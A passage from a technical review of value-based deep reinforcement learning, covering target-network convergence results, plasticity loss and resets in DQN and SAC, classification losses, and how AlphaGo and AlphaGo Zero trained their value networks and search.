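Waiting longer cannot help if F itself is above 1, as it is in the two-state example. Adding a term to the update cannot help there either, although Fellows and colleagues argue that such a term can always make complete fitting stable. They argue that it would not change the solution, because it vanishes when the current and target weights agree. With equal sampling and γ = 0.99, a term of strength c changes the factor from 2.97/2.5 to (2.97 + c)/(2.5 + c). This approaches 1 as c grows, and falls below 1 only if c is so negative that the fitting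 diverges. The claim that tuning can stabilise learning on any problem is therefore too strong.

A long wait between refreshes can even cause divergence. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) shows that lengthening the refresh period moves linear Q-learning gradually from its ordinary form towards fitting each fixed target completely. Either form can be stable when the other is not. Suppose state 2 has the value −2w instead of 2w, and the agent trains only on state 1. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each ordinary update multiplies w by 0.702, so w converges to zero. A complete fit multiplies w by −1.98, so w changes sign and grows at every refresh. In this example, learning converges if the target is refreshed every 10 updates but diverges if it is refreshed every 11.

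In Q-learning, the action with the highest estimated value can also change from one refresh to the next. Lee handles this by requiring the errors to shrink under the worst possible sequence of policies. This condition guarantees convergence, but a run won't necessarily diverge if the condition fails.

Lee finds a similar pattern for soft updates, which move the target weights a fraction of the way towards the current weights at every step. A small fraction behaves like a long refresh period. A follow-up, *Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026), averages the effects of all possible refresh periods, giving longer ones less weight. This replaces the refresh period, a whole number of updates, with a single setting between 0 and 1. Both papers mainly analyse average updates, without sampling noise.

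van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026), in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, include sampling noise and do not require linear features. They treat each update as a random operation on the weights. Leaving noise aside, their condition is that a change in the target weights must affect an update by less than the fitting step shrinks an existing error. If this holds for one refresh period, it holds for all of them. Baird's counterexample fails the condition, so it is no contradiction that it converges only with long periods.

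With noise, a slightly stricter condition guarantees that the weights come within a fixed distance of the solution. That distance depends on the step size but not on the refresh period. Van der Werf and colleagues assume without proof that neural networks meet their condition. They also assume that samples are independent and come from the same distribution, whereas DQN's replay memory changes as the agent learns.

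### A steadier path to the same solution

According to Kang, target networks stabilise the path the weights take during learning but do not change where they can settle. Once the weights have settled, the current and target weights are equal, so the average update is the same as in ordinary TD learning. With linear features, the weights settle where ordinary TD learning would if it were stable, so the values have the same error. Truncation and weight penalties, by contrast, can change the solution.

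This stability can come with slower learning. Ordinary Q-learning is already stable with a table, and Lee's formulas show how much a target network can slow it down. If we suppose that γ = 0.99, the step size is 0.1, and the agent updates every entry 2,500 times, the guaranteed upper bound on the error falls to about 8% of its starting size without a target network. If the agent refreshes its target only at the end of those updates, the bound falls only to 99%, because the whole period amounts to a single round of the Bellman update.

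In *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022) describe a target network as an implicit regulariser that is hard to adjust. They replace it with an explicit penalty on the network's outputs, whose strength can be tuned separately, and report that the agent learns from less experience and performs better.

With neural networks, it is less certain that training always leads to the same solution. Kang points out that each fit may have several local minima, and that even if the agent always finds the best fit, small changes in the targets may cause large changes in the result. Making training steadier could therefore change which solution a neural network reaches.

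### Networks so wide that they are nearly linear

The grid K that Achiam and colleagues used to describe the side effects of training is constant with linear features. In a neural network, it generally changes at every update, but it changes less in wider networks.

To see why, suppose a network has a million hidden units, with outputs scaled so that their sum stays moderate. Training can change the value by 1 while moving each weight by only about a thousandth, because a million tiny changes add up. The hidden units therefore respond to each screen almost as they did before training. The value is then nearly a linear function of the weights:

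Q(s,a; w) ≈ Q(s,a; w₀) + ∇Q(s,a; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the set of starting weights, and the slopes ∇Q(s,a; w₀) act as fixed features.

Cai and colleagues used this in 2019 to prove that TD learning and Q-learning converge with very wide networks. The Q-learning result also requires, in effect, that for every setting of the weights, the discounted value of the best next action is smaller, on average, than the value of the action taken. Chen and colleagues call such conditions highly artificial and say they are impossible to meet unless the discount factor is extremely small.

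Width alone cannot guarantee stability, because linear learning can diverge too. Even with K constant, Achiam and colleagues' proof of contraction requires the data to include every state-action pair, in addition to its strict limit on side effects. They think ordinary deep networks are unlikely to meet such conditions, and their analysis does not cover target networks.

Extra weights and a target network may work better together. According to Lee, Che and colleagues showed in 2024 that a target network can stabilise off-policy learning when the linear features are over-parameterised, meaning there are more weights than the data require. Their result is mainly about estimating values and needs further assumptions about the problem.

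Extra weights let the agent fit every sampled target exactly, as it could with a table. But the data must also include the states that supply the targets. When the agent trains only on state 1 in the two-state example, one weight is enough to fit the target exactly, yet w diverges because no update corrects the value of state 2.

In 2020, Fan and colleagues avoided the need for near-linearity by analysing DQN as fitted Q-iteration, which completes each regression before changing the targets. Fellows and colleagues describe this as a simplifying assumption. Under it, the error depends on how accurate each fit is. If no fit is off by more than e for any state and action, the final error is at most e/(1 − γ), plus whatever remains of the starting error. At γ = 0.99, fitting errors of 0.1 could therefore add up to an error of 10.

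Near-linear analysis also leaves out feature learning, which is much of what DQN does. When a network learns to detect a ball or a paddle, its hidden units respond differently to the screen, so K changes. In the version of the two-state example with a second parameter, u, the values converge only because u changes the ratio between them. If K stayed at its initial value, with w = 1 and u = 0, the same calculation would predict unlimited growth. Changing features can also do harm, as in the spiral example.

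None of these proofs covers DQN as DeepMind ran it on Atari:

| Result | Main assumptions | Does DQN on Atari meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues: the Q-learning update is a contraction | Every state and action in the data; very small side effects; no target network | Almost certainly not |
| Cai and colleagues: very wide networks converge | Nearly fixed features; for Q-learning, a restrictive condition on next-state values | No, its features change and γ is 0.99 |
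| Fan and colleagues: fitted Q-iteration has a bounded error | Each regression completed before the targets change | No, it only partly fits each set of targets |
| Zhang and colleagues: off-policy learning converges | Linear features; weight penalty and caps; shrinking step sizes | No |
| Chen and colleagues: Q-learning has a bounded error | Linear features; truncated next-state estimates; full exploration; tiny steps | No, it uses a neural network and clips TD errors instead |
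| Fellows and colleagues: a long enough refresh period gives stability | Fixed policy; stable complete fits; suitable step size | Partly: it has a long refresh period, but its policy changes and the stability of complete fits is unknown |
| Che and colleagues: off-policy value estimation is stable | Over-parameterised linear features; further structural assumptions | No, it has more weights than stored transitions, but its features change |
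| Lee: periodic, soft and averaged target updates converge | Linear features; errors that shrink under any sequence of policies | No |
| van der Werf and colleagues: weights come within a fixed distance of the solution | Independent samples from a fixed distribution; a contraction condition on the updates | No, its data distribution changes, and the contraction condition is unproven for its network |

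## Experiments on networks that lose the ability to learn

A value network can fail even while its estimates stay finite. One such failure is plasticity loss, in which the network gradually gets worse at fitting new targets, so the agent stops improving even when its experience contains what it needs. Value learning is especially prone to this because its targets keep changing. DQN's targets change every time the agent refreshes its target network, whereas an image classifier trains on the same labels throughout.

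The problem became prominent when researchers tried to make agents learn more from each transition. The replay ratio is the number of updates an agent makes per decision, and DQN's is 0.25. Raising the ratio should speed up learning, but raising it too far often makes the agent play worse.

### Features that lose their variety

DQN computes each action's value as a weighted sum of the outputs of the 512 units in its last hidden layer, plus a constant. These outputs are the network's learned features, and they help only if they vary in different ways from screen to screen. If all 512 outputs are exactly twice as large on one screen as on another, then, apart from the constant, each action's value on the first screen is twice its value on the second, whatever the output weights. For these two screens, the network is no more flexible than the single weight in the two-state example.

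Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured this loss of variety in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They split the features for a batch of states into independent directions and calculated the effective rank, which is the number of the strongest directions needed to reach 99% of the total strength. If four directions have strengths of 80, 15, 4 and 1, the effective rank is 3. If the strengths change to 97, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, it falls to 2.

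They first trained DQN offline, using only recorded play. On Atari, the effective rank often ended up between 20 and 100, out of a possible 512, and scores generally fell along with it. A dataset four times as large did not prevent the collapse. When agents collected their own data, a higher replay ratio made the rank fall sooner and lowered the scores.

The team then looked for the cause. In small grid mazes with known true values, fitting the network directly to those values kept the rank much higher. The rank still collapsed when the team evaluated one fixed policy or started each round of fitted Q-iteration with a new network. It stopped collapsing only when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns.

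The proposed mechanism is that gradient descent most quickly strengthens the directions that are already strongest in a network's features. This preference for simple features often helps a network generalise when the labels are fixed. In bootstrapping, however, the next targets come from a network that has already lost some detail, so the next fit can lose more, although rewards and the game's transitions can restore some of it. Kumar and colleagues proved versions of this argument for two simplified models, but not for an ordinary deep network.

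They also tried to prevent the collapse with a penalty for letting any one direction dominate. Offline, the penalty improved DQN on all 16 games tested, by a median of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, it improved Rainbow by a median of 20.6% but made DQN 11.5% worse. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the penalty only treats a symptom of the underlying problem.

### Units that stop responding

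A network can also lose flexibility one unit at a time. If a hidden unit's weighted sum becomes negative for every screen, its output is always zero and no longer responds to small changes in its weights, so gradient descent stops changing them. The unit recovers only if changes in earlier layers happen to make its weighted sum positive again for some screens.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied dormant units in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They called a unit dormant if the average size of its output, divided by the average for its layer, was below a small threshold. In DQN, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training. Most of these units stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the agent's scores.

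To find out why, the researchers trained a network to classify photographs. The number of dormant units fell over time when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. They then trained DQN on a fixed set of recorded play, and units still became dormant. When they replaced the changing targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant units fell. The changing targets were therefore a more likely cause than the changing data.

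Dormant units were also associated with a poorer ability to learn. Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN that already had many dormant units to copy a better agent. Its performance got worse as training went on, while a newly initialised network kept improving on the same task. This does not show that the dormant units caused the difference, because the networks' other weights differed too.

ReDo, a remedy for dormant units, regularly gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. The network's output barely changes, but the units can learn again. On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the drop in DQN's scores at high replay ratios. Resetting randomly chosen or highly active units in the same way made performance collapse.

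### Resets and the weight of early experience

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue that agents overfit their earliest experience and then cannot learn properly from what follows. They trained Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method for robot control that learns a policy network and a value network, called the critic. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 transitions, and the agent made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further transitions.

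To test whether a damaged agent fails because it collects useless data, the researchers gave a new network the replay memory of an agent that had failed at nine updates per step. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough and the problem was that the old network could not use them.

One simple treatment is to reset some or all of the network's weights at intervals while keeping the replay memory. Scores drop after each reset but usually recover fast, because the agent can relearn from its stored experience. Emptying the memory as well seriously harmed performance. On the Atari test with 100,000 decisions per game, resetting only the last layer of an agent called SPR raised its interquartile mean score from 38% to 48% of the human level. On robot-control tasks scored out of 1,000, resets raised the score of another agent, SAC, from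 501 to 656. The gains were largest when the agent made many updates per step (a high replay ratio). At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance.

Nikishin and colleagues' results with resets are compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that new networks did not prevent feature collapse. Kumar and colleagues measured rank in small mazes, while Nikishin and colleagues measured how well agents performed. A reset could improve performance even if bootstrapped targets still tended to reduce the rank again.

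Resets can fix problems other than overfitting. In one run, the value estimates diverged and did not return to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps, even though the agent used double Q-learning. With resets, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy. An agent that improves after a reset may therefore have had overfitted weights, inflated values or both.

### Whether feature collapse predicts failure

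The largest test of these explanations is *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It covers 612 training runs, mostly with SAC, on five simulated robots. The critics had 2,048 units per layer and no normalisation, which made failures common enough to study. The training program stopped a run if the critic's loss passed 100 million or its average value estimate passed a million.

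On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, more than three quarters of the critic's units became dormant at 16 updates per step. The agents kept improving despite this feature collapse, and their value estimates stayed in the hundreds. The collapse may still have harmed performance, because agents with regular resets finished ahead in all six paired comparisons.

On two other robots, some runs failed and others with identical settings did not. Bu and colleagues tested how well measurements at step 15,000 predicted which runs would fail by step 80,000. The table shows how often each measurement correctly identified the failed run in a pair where only one failed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

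| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of value estimates | 78% | 98% |
| Fall in effective rank after learning began | 79% | 94% |
| Share of dormant units | 38% | 37% |

Growing values were therefore a much better warning than dormant units, but only about as good as a fall in rank. The comparison favours value growth because the study defined failure as an explosion in the critic's loss or values. A different definition, such as a lasting drop in score, could change how these signals compare. One HalfCheetah run that continued to 200,000 steps ended below half its best score without triggering the stopping rule.

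Hussing and colleagues argued in 2024 that the failures Nikishin and colleagues attributed to overfitting came from inflated values that diverged early in training, when the data covered few of the possible actions. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments* (2026), Bordne and Biedenkapp added random noise to what simulated robots observed and found evidence for both explanations. On average, resets helped more as the noise increased, although they did not help on the easiest of the three tasks. In the hardest settings, diverging values became the main cause of failure.

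*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for another possible cause. If a network has fully fitted its old data when a new episode arrives, only the new episode contributes to the gradient. After k episodes, the newest one makes up only 1/k of the replay memory, so the gradient from new experience shrinks as training goes on. This calculation leaves out changes in the targets and assumes that the memory keeps everything, whereas in DQN the newest data's share stops shrinking once the memory is full. Wu and colleagues propose replaying recent transitions more often, and report that this improved several agents on Atari and robot-control tasks.

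They also examine K, the matrix Achiam and colleagues used to describe how updating one value changes the others. Random starting weights normally give K full rank, so training can adjust every value independently. But an agent starts each new round of fitting with the weights from the last one, and K is not guaranteed to have full rank with those weights. The theory therefore explains how the collapse could happen but does not show that it has to.

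### Why larger networks did not help

Larger networks usually perform better in other areas of deep learning, but they often made value-based agents worse, partly because of plasticity loss. When Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of DQN's layers, its scores improved only slightly, and about the same percentage of units became dormant. The standard-width network with ReDo did far better.

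Larger critics can also be less stable. At 16 updates per step on Walker2d, Bu and colleagues saw all ten runs with 2,048 units per layer fail. None of 24 runs with 256 units per layer failed, but those runs also used smaller minibatches.

Newer designs for robot control, such as BRO and SimBa, use larger critics and keep them stable with layer normalisation and regularisation. In 32 paired runs on Walker2d, Bu and colleagues found that layer normalisation alone reduced failures from 17 to none. It also kept the effective rank high and left almost no units dormant. But in the pairs where neither run failed, the normalised agents scored only about a third as much as the unnormalised ones. The runs lasted 80,000 steps, so the normalised agents may only have been learning more slowly.

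### Predicting a distribution over bins

Replacing DQN's squared-error regression with classification also helped larger networks. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) have the network predict probabilities for a row of bins, each standing for a value, instead of a single number per action.

In the earlier Breakout example, the target was 21.79. Suppose there are 101 bins, centred on the whole numbers from 0 to 100. The simplest exact method, called two-hot, divides the probability between the two nearest bins. It gives 21% to bin 21 and 79% to bin 22, because 0.21 × 21 + 0.79 × 22 = 21.79. The method that worked best, HL-Gauss, centres a bell curve on 21.79 and gives each bin the area of the curve above it. With the researchers' usual width, a standard deviation of three quarters of a bin, the result is:

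| Bin | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0% | 0% | 21% | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| HL-Gauss | 0.1% | 4.2% | 30.7% | 47.9% | 16.1% | 1.1% |

The average of this distribution is again 21.79. The agent computes the target from its value estimates as before and then converts it into probabilities. The spread is a choice made by the designer and does not describe how much the actual returns vary. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the target probabilities pᵢ and the network's probabilities qᵢ:

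L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

To choose an action, the agent turns each set of probabilities back into a single value by taking the average.

Across 60 Atari games, HL-Gauss clearly beat squared error. It also beat C51, an earlier method that uses the same classification loss but predicts the distribution of returns. The loss therefore seems to matter more than modelling that distribution.

The benefits were especially large for big networks. When one agent learned 63 variants of Asteroids, increasing the network's size to 44 million weights sharply lowered scores with squared error but slightly raised them with HL-Gauss. In another test, a single network with 80 million weights learned 40 games from recorded play and scored about 45% above the best previous result for this kind of training.

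Bins also limit the values. With bins from 0 to 100, no estimate can exceed 100, which rules out soft divergence. But this limit doesn't explain the gains, because Farebrother and colleagues saw no improvement over ordinary DQN when they kept the bins but trained their average with squared error.

Classification seems to help partly because it works better with noisy targets. The emulator normally repeats the previous action at random 25% of the time. With these repeats turned off, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well, so classification's advantage is probably smaller in games with little randomness.

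### Predictable scaling and long horizons

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, challenge the view that value learning is too erratic to plan for. For three robot-control methods, they measured how much experience D an agent needs to reach a given score at replay ratio u. The results fitted this curve:

D = D_min + (b/u)ᵃ

D_min is the least experience that could be enough, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve shows how much more computation is needed to save a given amount of experience. Suppose D_min is 200,000 steps, the second term is 400,000 at one update per step, and a is 0.5. Raising the replay ratio to 4 halves the second term, so the agent needs 400,000 steps instead of 600,000, but it makes 1.6 million updates instead of 600,000.

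The researchers fitted such curves to runs that used little data and compute, then used them to predict the requirements of larger runs. They also found that the best learning rate and minibatch size fall predictably as the replay ratio rises, and that lowering them helps to control overfitting and plasticity loss. However, they kept the network size constant and made each prediction for a particular task. Being able to predict the requirements for these tasks does not imply that more data and compute will solve much harder ones.

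*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tests harder tasks and reports a more pessimistic result. Even with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data, many offline methods stopped improving well short of the best possible performance. The paper attributes this mainly to long horizons, meaning many decisions between an action and its consequences. Methods that shortened the horizon scaled much better.

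Seohong Park makes a similar case in the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*. According to the summary in *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, Park argues that bias in bootstrapped targets compounds along the chain of estimates. A task ten times as long might need γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99, which makes the error bound for fitted Q-iteration, e/(1 − γ), ten times as large. Training on ten real rewards before each value estimate cuts the number of links in the chain by a factor of ten. The Wayfarer agent also shortens the chain, because it can cross a whole room as a single action.

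However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, and only one leads to a reward, 20 moves later. An objective that counts rewards over ten moves gives both doors the same score. A target that adds a value estimate to the ten real rewards can still account for the later reward, but only if the estimate is accurate.

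These results are compatible. Value-based methods can scale predictably on tasks they already learn well, and classification losses and normalisation let them use larger networks. But errors still build up over long chains of estimates, and this remains the stronger reason to doubt that scale alone will be enough.

Some reinforcement learning for language models avoids bootstrapping by dropping the value network. In 2024, DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of four answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.5, and training makes the two correct answers more likely and the others less likely. The average serves as a Monte Carlo estimate of the question's value, so no network has to learn it. DeepSeek's researchers dropped the value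 network partly because it is usually about as large as the language model, which adds a lot of memory and computation. They also noted that the reward usually arrives only at the end of an answer, which makes it hard to learn accurate values for each word. However, the model has to write several complete answers to each question, and when only the final result earns a reward, every word in an answer receives the same credit.

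## The Go demonstration: how AlphaGo learned to judge positions

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network without bootstrapping. The training targets were the results of finished games, so they did not rise when the network's own estimates did. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board wins. The game suits this method because the result is the only reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount. A value of 0.4 therefore means a 70% chance of winning.

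A program could in principle find the result of any Go position under perfect play by searching every continuation. There are far too many continuations to search, so Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, used neural networks to make the search smaller. A policy network narrows the search to promising moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop partway through a game.

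### Learning to propose moves

The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. It has 13 convolutional layers and receives 48 grids of facts about the board, such as the colour of each stone and the number of empty points next to its group. Silver's team trained it to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million positions from 160,000 online games. On positions held back for testing, the best version predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

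That version was too slow for matches because it averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took 55 milliseconds per position. The version that played in matches took about 5 milliseconds and was right 55.4% of the time. When each network guided AlphaGo's search, the more accurate one won only 5% of games against the match version, presumably because it had time to examine far fewer positions.

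The team also trained a much simpler rollout policy, which scores moves using small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it could choose a move in two millionths of a second. That speed let the program play games to the end during a search. These quick simulated games are called rollouts.

Predicting human moves is not the same as winning, so the researchers copied the policy network and improved the copy through self-play. After each game, the update for a move a in position s was:

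w ← w + αz∇log p(a|s)

Here p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move, and z is the result. A win makes all the network's moves in that game more likely, and a loss makes them less likely. This method, REINFORCE, needs no value estimates. Each opponent was an earlier version of the network picked at random from a growing pool, which kept the network from learning to beat only its current self.

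The self-play training took a day and 1.28 million games. The improved network then won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 games before every move.

### Learning to predict the winner

The value network has a similar design to the policy network, but its output is a single number between −1 and 1. Its loss function is the squared difference between that number and the result of the game:

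L(w) = E[(z − v(s; w))²]

w ← w + α(z − v(s; w))∇v(s; w)

The game's result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, is a Monte Carlo target. Suppose the network outputs 0.2 for a position. The error is 0.8 if the player to move wins and −1.2 if that player loses. If the player wins 60% of the time, these errors cancel on average (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4 × 1.2), so the estimate stays at 0.2, the correct value for a 60% chance of winning.

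Because this target does not move with the weights, the feedback that caused divergence in the two-state example can't occur.

The training data came from more than 30 million games of self-play. For each game, the program picked a random move number up to 450. The policy network trained on human games played every move before that point. The program then made one random legal move, and the improved policy network played both sides to the end. Only the position just after the random move went into the training set, together with the game's result.

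The game results therefore show how the improved policy plays, but other policies chose the positions. By Sutton and Barto's definition, that mismatch makes the training off-policy. The value network is also a function approximator, so two parts of the deadly triad were present. The third, bootstrapping, was absent, so the mismatch could not make the estimates diverge. The random moves also helped by making the positions more varied.

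### Why whole games led to memorisation

The main difficulty was overfitting. Silver's team first trained the value network on complete human games, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on the test games. The network had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. When the team trained it on only one position from each self-play game, the error was 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set.

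Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result. Suppose 100 successive positions are roughly even, and Black goes on to win. All 100 are labelled "Black wins", so the network can reduce its error by learning to recognise this particular game. For example, it could predict a Black win whenever it sees a group of stones that stayed in one corner throughout. If 100 similar positions come from 100 different games instead, Black wins about half of them, and the best prediction is that the game is even, which is correct.

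The human games supplied about 184 positions each, so memorising one game's result could reduce the error on all of them. The self-play data had only one position per game, so memorising a result could help with only that position. Shuffling the positions, as DQN's replay memory does, would make each minibatch more varied, but positions from the same game would still share a label.

Both training sets had about 30 million positions, but the human set had only 160,000 independent game results, while the self-play set had 30 million. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of removing the correlation from the effect of having nearly 200 times as many independent results. The test errors of 0.37 and 0.234 are also hard to compare, because one comes from human games and the other from self-play. The clearest evidence of improvement is that the gap between training and test error shrank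 from 0.18 to 0.008.

A network can train on whole games without memorising their results. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo's successor, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a single network to predict both moves and results from the same collection of human games. They gave the error in the predicted result only a hundredth of its normal weight. That error was 0.177 on the training data and 0.185 on the test data, again a gap of only 0.008. Every position has its own move to predict, so the network had to learn features that described the position, and the small weight meant that memorising results would do little to reduce the training loss.

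### How the search uses both networks

AlphaGo chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation starts at the top of the tree and follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the simulations that have gone through that move. P(s,a) is the probability the policy network gives it. N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c controls how much the program explores. The second term starts high for moves with a high P(s,a) and shrinks as the search visits them. On the opponent's turn, the program uses the same rule from the opponent's point of view.

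When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position there with both the value network and a rollout:

V = (1 − λ)v(s) + λz

In this formula, z is the result of the rollout and λ is one half, so the rollout and the value network's estimate count equally. The program includes V in the average for every move on the path.

Suppose AlphaGo is choosing between moves A and B, which have policy probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. To keep the example small, c is 1 and each simulation adds one position to the tree. All evaluations are from AlphaGo's point of view:

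| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed | Value network | Rollout | V | New average for that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.4 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.30 | A | −0.6 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.42 | B | 0.2 | +1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.86 | B | 0.4 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.85 | B | 0.2 | −1 | −0.4 | 0.30 |

A and B start with equal scores, so the first simulation tries A, which has the higher probability. The second simulation follows A one move deeper and finds a strong reply for the opponent, so A's average drops below zero. The search then switches to B. After five simulations, B has three visits and A has two, so AlphaGo plays B, even though the policy network gave A a higher probability.

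A real search runs many thousands of simulations. AlphaGo used a c of 5 and added a position to the tree only after about 40 visits. With more simulations, the opponent's best replies get most of the visits, so a move's average approaches its value against those replies.

Averaging also makes the search less vulnerable to the overestimation that affected DQN. A single wrong evaluation among 1,000 can change an average by at most 0.002, whereas DQN's target takes the highest estimate, however wrong it is. For the same reason, AlphaGo plays the most visited move instead of the one with the highest average. But averaging can't remove an error that the value network makes in every position of a branch.

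The search uses value estimates to evaluate earlier positions, which is a form of bootstrapping. Silver and colleagues compare the mixture of estimates and results to TD(λ). But the 2016 program used the search's averages only to help choose the next move, never as training targets for the value network, so an error in one search could not affect later training.

### Value network or search?

To measure what each component contributed, the team ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with some components removed. Each had five seconds per move on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and eight graphics processors. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning about 79% of games:

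| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1,457 |

The versions without the policy network used a simpler set of move probabilities based on local patterns. For comparison, the best rival program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1,929.

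Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, compared with 713 for the rollouts and 813 for the policy network, so the value network was the least important of the three by this measure. With only the policy network and rollouts, AlphaGo would still have been well ahead of every earlier program. In direct games, the version with rollouts alone beat the version with the value network alone 61% of the time.

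These differences understate what the value network could do, because it and the rollouts can partly replace each other. Without the policy network, the value network had an Elo rating of 1,655, compared with 1,457 for rollouts. Rollouts reach a real result but through weak play, while the value network estimates the result of much stronger play but can be wrong. An equal mixture of the two won 95% of its games against rollouts alone and 99% against the value network alone.

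On positions from human games, the value network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts with the fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as 100 rollouts with the improved policy network and used 15,000 times less computation. Playing full games with the improved policy network takes far too long during a search, so AlphaGo needed the value network to estimate how those games would turn out.

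Search also made a large difference. The policy network alone had a rating of 1,517, almost 1,400 points below the complete program. That gap also reflects the loss of the value network and rollouts, because a program that never looks ahead has no future positions to evaluate. With two seconds per move, using eight graphics processors instead of one also raised the rating, from 2,181 to 2,890. A version spread over many machines, with 176 graphics processors, reached 3,140.

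Credit for AlphaGo's play can't be divided neatly between the value network and the search, because the search needed evaluations, and their accuracy mattered more when the search could compare thousands of them. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) describes the program as a combination of fairly standard parts and concludes that pattern recognition alone would not have produced superhuman play.

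### The match results

The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, the larger version played the European champion, Fan Hui, and won all five formal games. It also won three of five informal games, in which each player had much less time. The research team counted only the formal games, as both sides had agreed before the match. With the informal games included, AlphaGo's record was 8–2 rather than 5–0. Ten games are too few to show that it was weaker at faster speeds.

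In March 2016, a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, losing only game four. Its networks were larger, and its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself using search, which were better training data than the earlier games between policy networks. The team repeated this process several times, so each new value network learned from better play.

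The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, which surprised the commentators. As Dean explains, the policy network trained on human games gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A move with such a low probability gets only a small exploration bonus, so AlphaGo must have chosen it because it evaluated the positions that followed as good.

*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), DeepMind's own retrospective, presents the match as the start of the modern era in AI. For the study of value functions, the match matters more narrowly because it showed that a network could learn to judge Go positions well enough to guide a search, which many experts had thought was at least a decade away. The training avoided bootstrapping, so the match provided little evidence about whether bootstrapped values are stable.

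### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned without any human games. It started with random weights and had only the rules of Go built in. A single network took only the positions of the stones as input and produced both the move probabilities p and the value v. The program used no rollouts, so every evaluation of an unfinished game came from the network.

Its main change was to use search results as training targets. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move. It then trained the network to predict the share of visits each move had received, written π, as well as the winner of the game:

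L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖w‖²

The last term discourages large weights. In the example above, the search visited A twice and B three times, so the targets would be 40% for A and 60% for B. The network had given them 70% and 30%, so training would move its probabilities towards B, and the next search from a similar position would try B sooner.

This creates a cycle in which search finds better moves than the network suggests, the network learns to suggest those moves, and the next search starts from better suggestions. The cycle resembles policy iteration, a dynamic programming method that alternates between estimating the values of a policy and using those values to improve it. In AlphaGo Zero, the search does the improving, and the results of complete games show how good the improved policy is.

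AlphaGo Zero trained for three days on 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and by the end it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues report that its strength rose smoothly, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting that earlier work on self-play had suggested.

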